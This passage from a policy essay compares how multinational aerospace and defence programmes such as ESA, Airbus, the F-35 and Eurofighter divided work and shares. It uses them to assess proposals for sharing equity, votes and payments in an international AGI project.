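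The difficulty is that no country has to pay until it knows which companies won contracts. SpaceNews points out that countries may hesitate to provide funding if their companies aren't guaranteed contracts, and de Selding reports doubts in the industry that governments will agree to subsidise one another.

ESA's table of pledges supports the doubters. France, Germany and Spain pledged €711 million of the challenge's €902 million, and assigned 99 percent of their money to rockets from their own countries. The UK left most of its €144 million unassigned. The companies were free of the return rule, but the ministers applied a stricter version of it, since juste retour lets French money pay a German company as long as the totals balance.

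### Airbus and the trouble with owners who are also suppliers

Airbus also began with national shares. Under a 1967 agreement to build the A300 airliner, France and Britain were to take 37.5 percent each and West Germany 25 percent. The British government withdrew in 1969, doubting that the aircraft would sell. Hawker Siddeley, the British company designing the wings, was harder to replace than the government. It stayed as a supplier, partly at its own expense and partly with German money.

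French and German companies set up the Airbus consortium in 1970, each holding half. A Spanish company joined in 1971 with 4.2 percent and British Aerospace in 1979 with 20 percent, which left the French and German partners with 37.9 percent each. The work roughly followed these shares. The French built the cockpit and part of the central fuselage, the Germans built most of the rest of the fuselage, the British built the wings, and the Spanish built the horizontal tail.

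The Airbus partners owned the consortium jointly, but each sold parts to it and did not have to show the others its costs. If British Aerospace charged an extra £1 million for wings, it received the full £1 million and bore only 20 percent of the resulting fall in joint profit, so it was £800,000 better off. A partner with a 37.9 percent share would have gained £621,000. Every partner therefore had a reason to overcharge, like the copper and zinc monopolists in Cournot's example.

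In 2001 the partners merged their Airbus operations into a single company. EADS, which combined the French, German and Spanish partners, held 80 percent, and Britain's BAE Systems held 20 percent. A shareholder in a single company gains when total costs fall, whichever country the saving comes from.

The factories still worked differently after the merger. Engineers in Hamburg were designing the wiring for the A380, a giant airliner, with an older version of the software than their colleagues in Toulouse used. Each aircraft had about 530 kilometres of wiring. When the German sections reached Toulouse for final assembly, some of the cables were too short, and workers had to refit them by hand. Deliveries fell about two years behind, and in October 2006 EADS expected the delays to reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion by 2010. Governments had wanted work in both cities, which made the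 mistake more likely and harder to notice. Still, it's hard to blame juste retour alone, since a purely national company can also use incompatible software.

Governments interfered more directly in the A400M, a military transport aircraft. Seven European states ordered 180 of them in 2003 at a fixed price of about €20 billion. Airbus had preferred an engine from Pratt & Whitney Canada, but governments pressed for a European one, and four companies from four countries had to develop it from scratch. Problems with the engine's control software contributed to a delay of about four years. In 2010 the customers agreed to pay €2 billion more and to advance another €1.5 billion against future exports, and they later took 170 aircraft instead of 180.

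All seven states stayed in the programme. By then they had no other new European transport aircraft to buy, so their staying is weak evidence of whether they liked the bargain. But it shows that a fixed price gives limited protection to customers who need the supplier to survive.

### The F-35 and the price of expelling a supplier

The F-35 fighter is a much less equal partnership. The United States paid for more than 90 percent of its development, and eight other countries bought a place in one of three tiers:

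- The United Kingdom, alone in the first tier, contributed about \$2 billion.
- Italy contributed about \$1 billion and the Netherlands \$800 million, in the second tier.
- Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark contributed between roughly \$110 million and \$175 million each, in the third tier.

In the F-35 programme, a higher tier of partnership gave a country more influence over the design and more staff in the programme office, but no guaranteed share of the work. Companies in partner countries could compete for contracts, which were supposed to go to the bid that offered the best value.

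British companies make about 15 percent of each F-35 by value, including the rear fuselage, the ejector seat and the system that lets one version land vertically. The UK planned to buy 138 of more than 3,000 aircraft, so a share based on orders would have been under 5 percent. BAE Systems had joined the American manufacturer Lockheed Martin's team early, and Rolls-Royce had lift technology that was hard to replace. Like a Supplier in the three-state example, the British were paid for what they added to the project.

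By 2003 several partners without such an advantage had complained about how little work they were getting, and Lockheed Martin began to direct some contracts to particular countries. Some partners still did well overall without firm guarantees. By 2020 Canada had paid about \$540 million into the programme, and its companies had won contracts worth roughly \$1.8 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a cost to taxpayers and the second is company revenue before costs.

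The United States, the strongest member of the F-35 programme, removed Turkey within days of Turkey taking delivery of a Russian air-defence system in July 2019. It feared the system could help Russia learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey had planned to buy 100 F-35s, and its companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts.

The Pentagon put the one-off cost of finding and preparing new suppliers at \$500 million to \$600 million, around 0.15 percent of what the United States expected to spend buying the aircraft. Turkey stood to lose its aircraft, about \$9 billion in future work and, by its own account, \$1.4 billion it had already paid.

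The Pentagon first planned to stop using Turkish parts in the F-35 by March 2020, but some were still arriving in 2022 because replacing them early would have delayed aircraft. Both sides chose to keep trading while Turkey was being expelled from the program. If Turkey had stopped deliveries at once, the remaining members would have paid more and Turkish companies would have lost the income.

Expulsion cost little because other companies could learn to make the parts. ASML's lithography machines or TSMC's chips would be much harder to replace, and the three-state project would lose 30 if it expelled the Supplier. A project could protect itself by paying for alternative suppliers in advance, but the first suppliers would probably notice and might ask for compensation if they were expelled for reasons unrelated to the project.

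### Fighters without a clear leader

Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed together, ties work to the number of aircraft each country plans to buy. When the countries agreed on production in the late 1990s, the shares were:

| Country | Aircraft planned | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 232 | 37% |
| Germany | 180 | 29% |
| Italy | 121 | 20% |
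| Spain | 87 | 14% |

Dividing work by planned orders is simple and hard to dispute, but it tempts governments to announce large orders to win work and cut them later. In the Eurofighter programme, Britain and Germany each planned to buy 250 aircraft and expected 33 percent of the work. When Germany wanted far fewer, the partners spent years renegotiating. The programme also has four final assembly lines, one in each partner country, and the left and right wings come from different countries.

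In 1985, France left the talks that led to Eurofighter because it wanted to lead the design and needed a lighter aircraft that could land on a carrier. It then built the Rafale by itself. A larger work share would not have kept France in the talks, because it could build a fighter without the others and the aircraft they wanted did not meet its needs.

The same dispute has recurred in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a project for a fighter with accompanying drones that France and Germany announced in 2017 and Spain joined in 2019. Each country was to get a third of the work. Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale, was to lead development of the fighter, but Airbus represents both Germany and Spain, so it can have two thirds of the work to Dassault's one third. Dassault argues that it can't be responsible for an aircraft if it can't choose the suppliers. In 2025 German industry heard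 that Dassault wanted about 80 percent of the work on the fighter, which Dassault denied. The governments hoped to settle the dispute by the end of that year but failed.

France again wants an aircraft that can land on a carrier and carry nuclear weapons, and Germany needs neither. That old disagreement makes the argument about percentages of the work much harder to resolve. FCAS is perhaps the closest of these cases to the example with a strong solo option, because Dassault has built a fighter without partners and says it could do so again.

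Britain, Italy and Japan are using a different structure for their next fighter, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of Edgewing, the joint venture that is designing it. No partner can outvote the other two, and Edgewing has authority over the design, which reduces the need for one national company to lead. Equal ownership doesn't settle how much technology the partners will share, and Italy's defence minister complained in 2025 that Britain was holding some back. The aircraft is due in 2035, so it is too early to say whether the partners will keep equal shares through the expensive part of the work.

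### Which rules kept strong and weak members in?

| Programme | Who gets the work | Who stayed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | Contracts follow payments | 23 members, most of which raised their pledges in 2025 | Less choice of suppliers |
| Airbus before 2001 | Work roughly follows ownership | Britain's government left in 1969; British Aerospace joined in 1979 | Owners profited by overcharging for parts |
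| A400M | Work divided among the buyers' industries | All seven states, with fewer aircraft | Delay, partly from the choice of engine |
| F-35 | Companies compete, with some contracts directed to partners | All but Turkey, which the United States removed | Partners can't count on contracts |
| Eurofighter | Work follows planned orders | Four states, after France left the talks | Duplicated factories and inflated orders |
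| FCAS | A third for each country | All three, but deadlocked at the end of 2025 | Who leads the design |
| GCAP | Three equal owners | All three founders | Sharing technology |

Guaranteed contracts seem to have mattered most to the weaker members. Poland would have had little reason to quadruple its contribution to ESA if nearly all the money had gone to French and German companies. The stronger members cared more about control. France leads on Ariane and the United States leads on the F-35 because each pays for most of the project. In 1985 and in FCAS, France expected to lead even though no partner paid for most of the work, and a work share did not satisfy it.

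This pattern comes from a biased sample, because programmes that survive leave decades of contracts, audits and memoirs, while talks that fail in the first year may leave only a press release. Some failures are well documented, such as Europa, a rocket that European states tried to build in the 1960s with a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage. It never put a satellite into orbit, and ESA replaced the organisation behind it in 1975. Anyone who looked only at ESA would overestimate how well dividing rockets by nationality works.

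The programmes that survived also had favourable conditions. Most of ESA's members could not have run a space programme alone, and the smaller F-35 partners could not have built a comparable fighter. Going alone was such a poor option that these states might have stayed under almost any rule for dividing the work.

### What an AGI project could share out

Training the largest model, the central part of the work, would be hard to divide. Airbus can build a wing in Wales and send it to Toulouse because the wing has a fixed design and the two sites have agreed where it will be attached. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly adjust the same model and exchange the results. Google has trained models across several data centres, but it owned them all and used its own software. Rival companies in three countries would have to agree on every tool they used, as Airbus's Hamburg and Toulouse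 sites failed to do, and show one another their most valuable methods. Each extra site would also be another place where somebody could steal the model.

Much of the other spending is easier to spread:

- Members could build data centres for serving the finished model, which don't all have to be in one place.
- Suppliers could provide chips, memory and equipment, as they already do.
- Countries with spare electricity could host computers or sell power.
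- Several countries could test the model separately, and the duplication would be useful because one team may catch what another missed.
- Local companies could build applications for their own languages, hospitals and schools.

A project that copied ESA's rule would also have to decide which country is credited with the money spent on the training machine. Suppose the Leader pays in 60 and two other members pay in 20 each, and 70 of the 100 goes on a machine in the Leader's territory. If contracts count by location, only 30 is left for the other two, who are due 40. Their average coefficient could be at most 0.75, which is below the minimum that ESA's convention allows.

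But suppose half of the machine's cost pays for equipment from the Supplier's companies, and each contract counts toward the state whose companies do the work. The Supplier has then received 35, much more than its due. If the Challenger still gets its full 20, the Leader gets only 45 of the 60 it is due, so the Leader is now the one with a coefficient of 0.75. The members would need to settle how to count contracts before they agreed on percentages, since the same spending can leave either side with a grievance.

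They would also do better to balance returns over the whole project than within each part of it, which is how ESA treats its separate programmes. Otherwise the Challenger could claim a fifth of the training work even if it already had plenty of data centres to build. The Challenger might insist on that anyway, because training is where its engineers would learn most. Working in a common training team, under one technical leadership, would teach them some of this without splitting the model among national sites. But they could take that know-how home, and the Leader may be less willing to hand it over than a building contract.

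## Would the shares proposed for a joint AGI project hold?

Work contracts leave open who would own the finished system and collect its profits. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes percentage shares, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The note says that it is work in progress and that many of its details are probably wrong, but they are specific enough to test.

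### Who pays in an "Intelsat for AGI"

The project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight would share 15 percent. Another 23 percent would go on sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. The last 10 percent would be given to countries "in good standing", mainly those that don't train frontier models without the project's permission. They would divide half of it equally and half in proportion to population.

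The founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so only the free 10 percent is plainly a side payment. If buyers pay the same price as founders, the holders of the other 90 percent cover the whole cost, and the United States pays 52/90 of it, or 58 percent. Suppose the project costs 20 and earns 120, for the same net worth of 100 as in the three-state example.

| Holder | Equity | Pays in | Receives | Net gain |
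|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 11.6 | 62.4 | 50.8 |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.7 |
| Buyers | 23% | 5.1 | 27.6 | 22.5 |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

If the United States is the Leader, it gains barely more than the 50 it could make alone. With the same net worth, it would lose by joining a project that cost more than about 35, because it pays for most of the free equity.

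China, the most likely Challenger, could join the project, but Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to have it as a founder. China's free equity would be worth about 1, compared with the 10 that the Challenger can make alone. To match that 10 by joining, China would also have to buy about 9 percent of the project. Each percent would cost 0.22 at the founders' price and return 1.2, so the right to buy at that price would be the main concession to China.

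Together, the eight other founders would gain less than the 20 that the Supplier alone is guaranteed in the core, and only four of them are included because of their place in the chip supply chain. Forethought leaves Taiwan out to make Chinese membership more likely, though Taiwan could apply later. The proposal therefore offers least to the states whose inputs are hardest to replace. Those states might still accept, since chokepoint holders have obtained so little until now.

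Roughly 10 units would go to countries outside the three-state bargain as free equity. In the example, the three states can give up only 5 before some pair does better by leaving, so they would have to gain at least 5 in return. Forethought hopes they would, because countries with a stake would have less reason to steal the models or race against the project.

### What the other founders' votes are worth

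In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik adapted the Shapley value to voting. For each order in which members could vote for a motion one at a time, the pivotal member is the one whose votes carry it. A member's Shapley–Shubik power index is the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal. Forethought would let a simple majority settle most questions. On those questions, with 52 percent of the votes, the United States would be pivotal in every order, so its index would be 1 and every other member's would be 0.

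Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. But equity that companies buy would carry no votes, and Forethought doesn't say whether it counts towards the total.

If decisions need two thirds of all equity and only founders vote, the founders together hold just 67 percent. All nine would then have to agree if the eight other than the United States hold equal stakes. If only voting equity counts and companies have bought the full 23 percent, the United States has at least 52 of the remaining 77 points, which is more than two thirds. Only the condition about founders would then prevent it from deciding alone, and the draft treaty at the end of the note omits that condition.

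| Type of decision | Who must agree | US index | Index of each other founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The United States | 100% | 0% |
| Major, two thirds of all equity, only founders voting | All nine founders | 11% | 11% |
| Major, two thirds of voting equity and of founders | The United States and five others | 44% | 7% |
| Major, two thirds of voting equity only | The United States | 100% | 0% |

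The draft treaty's list of major decisions also leaves out budgets, prices and dividends. The United States could presumably reinvest the profits for years by ordinary vote, and the other members' equity would pay nothing in the meantime.

The index counts only votes, but the other founders would also have physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model and give each founder a part, so that unlocking it would require two thirds of them. These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project. But if any founder could use the switches alone, it could also threaten to stop the project unless it received a larger share.

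### Why either side would sign

Forethought lists cost-sharing first among the reasons for the United States to join. Cost-sharing alone wouldn't persuade a government that expected a profit, because the United States would save 42 percent of the cost and give up 48 percent of the revenue. Its partners would have to make the project more valuable, which they could do by contributing talent, giving the project priority for scarce chips and persuading ASML and TSMC to expand production.

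The other states could also threaten to withhold lithography machines, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI or build their own "Airbus for AGI". Forethought even mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. It accepts that many of these demands seem unlikely today, but expects states to behave differently if they believe AGI could soon leave them powerless. It adds that the threats needn't be very credible, because the United States would keep most of the control.

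An American government that expected AGI to transform the world within a few years might take the threats more seriously, but it would also value sole control more. The other founders' main reason to join is that they would otherwise have little say over AGI and little claim on its benefits. Forethought suggests that they form a coalition before approaching Washington. This would help most if they had a fallback project.

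### How Intelsat moved its shares

The United States started with an even larger share of Intelsat. The 1964 agreements (UK Treaty Series, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966) gave each member a quota that set its votes, ownership, costs and return on capital.

| Member | Quota | Share of the estimated \$200 million cost |
|---|---|---|
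| United States | 61.0% | \$122 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | \$16.8 million |
| France and West Germany, each | 6.1% | \$12.2 million |
| Canada | 3.75% | \$7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75% | \$5.5 million |
| Japan | 2.0% | \$4 million |

The quotas were estimates of how much each country would use the system, based on international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted, which raised the US quota. The paper gives that quota as 60.1 percent, but the treaty's figure of 61.0 percent fits the other rules better. Countries that joined later could take at most 17 percent in total, which left the United States with at least 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.6 percent. If it had started with 60.1 percent, its share could have fallen to 49.9 percent, short of a majority.

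Fourteen kinds of decision needed the votes of the largest member plus 12.5 more, so the United States had a veto but needed allies. After 60 days without agreement, 8.5 extra votes were enough for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so on those decisions Europe could delay the United States but not stop it. The fourteen included decisions on budgets and on charges for using the satellites, both of which Forethought's draft for AGI would leave to the American majority.

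The United States got favourable terms in Intelsat at the start in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) describes a plan to adjust investment shares every year. A new member would receive either a share set by its use of the satellites or a base share. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, members whose shares grew paid those whose shares shrank. If Intelsat had been worth \$500 million, a rise from 2 to 3 percent would have cost a member \$5 million.

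The 1973 Intelsat agreements capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. They also moved management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself by 1979. Intelsat later lost much of its business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Forethought's AGI treaty would likewise be temporary, with a permanent agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But Intelsat's other members were gaining alternatives when they renegotiated, whereas a country that hosted the first AGI might need its partners less after five years and could then demand a larger share. Adjusting shares by use would also put its partners at risk, because a member that controlled prices and access could limit how much the others used.

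### Buying into the companies instead

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and letting governments and individuals around the world buy their shares. The model might limit any one country to, say, 20 percent of the shares. It needs no new international organisation and already partly exists, since anyone with access to the stock market can invest in Alphabet or Meta.

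Profits and control could go to different investors. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares 1,000. Suppose a company has 90 class A shares, nine class B shares and one class C share. The holder of the class C share would have 85 percent of the votes and 1 percent of the profits. A country with 20 class A shares would have a fifth of the profits but less than 2 percent of the votes.

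Buying shares gives a country a side payment only if somebody sells them to it below the market price. Shares bought at the market price still act as a hedge, because they would rise in value if an American company won the race. This would offset some of the harm of losing, but Bostrom accepts that China might still run its own programme in case the United States refused to sell it the most advanced systems.

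Bostrom also argues that shareholding would spread the gains more evenly than an American government project. On the Gini scale, where 1 means one person has everything, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership and 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally. A joint project with free equity for poorer countries could be more equal than either.

### Payments from the leader

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes offers the United States could make to keep its lead and persuade others to accept safety rules, including money, military protection, a place in discussions and limited access to AI. It could, for example, share models one to three generations old, or a system that only designs medicines. Allies such as Taiwan might receive money and protection for supplying the project, and rivals might receive defensive technology for stopping dangerous development.

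Justen calls these payments benefit-sharing if they leave the balance of power roughly unchanged, and power-sharing if they significantly strengthen the recipient. Benefit-sharing may not be enough for China, because the United States could break its promise and keep the technology after China had closed its programme. Justen therefore suggests small steps that each side can reverse, with China at first halting its programme but not dismantling it. The two sides could also place valuable resources in escrow, which either side would lose if it broke the agreement.

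AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, goes much further. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, publish all AI research and delay superintelligence until 2040. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Publishing the research gives away know-how, the side payment that is hardest to take back, and would improve what every country with enough chips could achieve on its own. Transfers alone could not hold such a deal together. The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a country that broke the deal would risk losing its computing hardware.

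### When the laggard has to pay

The payment might also have to go to the leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines agreements in which AI chips contain a secure processor that can prove how the chips were used or block forbidden uses.

They give the agreement a value of 1 to each of two states. A state that stays outside has a chance p of winning the race, which is worth w, and a chance d of a disaster that ruins both. Losing is worth nothing. The leader joins without payment only if:

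w(1 − d)p < 1

If w is 1.5 and d is 10 percent, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing, so it refuses. Aarne and Petrie note that the laggard could then offer concessions. If the two states can transfer value without loss, the same formula gives the size of the concession needed.

| Value of winning (w) | Chance of disaster (d) | Leader needs from the laggard | Most the laggard would give |
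|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 2.5 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2.5 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.65 |

A bargain is possible in every row except the third. It requires w(1 − d) to be no more than 2, the total value of the agreement to both states. The leader will accept less if racing is more dangerous, so evidence about that danger could reduce what the laggard has to give up by more than skilful bargaining would. The formula treats defeat as no better than a disaster for both sides, which probably overstates how much a laggard would give up.

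### How the five proposals compare

| Proposal | Form of payment | Who pays whom | When | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Free equity and cheap model access | Investors pay countries that stop frontier training | Mostly once the project earns profits | Loss of AI trade, kill switches and the divided model |
| Bostrom | Company shares | Investors pay companies or existing owners, then share the profits | Purchase now, profits later | Property law and influential shareholders |
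| Justen | Money, limited AI access, protection | The United States pays allies and rivals | In stages | Reputation, inspections and escrow |
| AI 2040 | Published research | Leading companies give it to everyone | From 2029 in the scenario | The threat to destroy computing power |
| Aarne and Petrie | Any concession the leader values | The laggard pays the leader | On joining | Chips that verify or enforce the rules |

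### Would a likely winner sell, and would the shares keep their value?

A state that expects to win has little reason to give up part of the prize. Suppose racing would destroy 20 percent of the prize's value and the winner would take the rest. If the United States cared only about its average profit, it would accept a 52 percent share only if it put its chance of winning at 65 percent or less. Majority control might persuade it to accept less money, but the other founders would then have even less protection.

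Company owners can make the same calculation. Bostrom notes that several leading AI companies have stayed private because they could raise enough money without a stock-market listing, which might force them to reveal secrets to competitors. In a discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one reader wants to dilute existing owners heavily and put most of the new investment into safety research. The dilution would spread control more widely but give the owners less reason to agree.

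Equity is also worth little if its owner can't collect the profits. Under Forethought's plan, the eight smaller founders would pay 16.7 percent of the cost for 15 percent of the revenue, so they would break even if revenue was 1.11 times the cost. If they saw only a one in four chance that the United States would honour their shares, revenue would have to be 4.4 times the cost for them to expect to break even. A successful AGI project might easily earn that much, but the United States would also be most tempted to seize the shares if the profits were enormous.

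Bostrom argues that property law could protect the shares because it is older and better tested than any new AGI treaty, and because rich and powerful Americans would defend it if they owned shares too. He would also spread data centres across several countries and let a group of those countries switch off the American ones. But a government with superintelligence might no longer need its wealthy supporters or the foreign data centres. It could also leave the shares alone and tax the profits heavily, so Bostrom wants a promise against confiscatory taxes as well. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

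### What governments have offered

No government appears to have publicly offered foreign states equity in a joint AGI project. American offers have mostly been commercial sales of chips.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments could use these to compare estimates of the danger, but the announcement included no offer to share AI profits or control.

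In the recent chip and trade deals, most of the money goes to the leader, the United States, which takes a percentage of chip sales to China and receives Taiwanese investment in American factories. Neither payment gives the payer a share of AGI.
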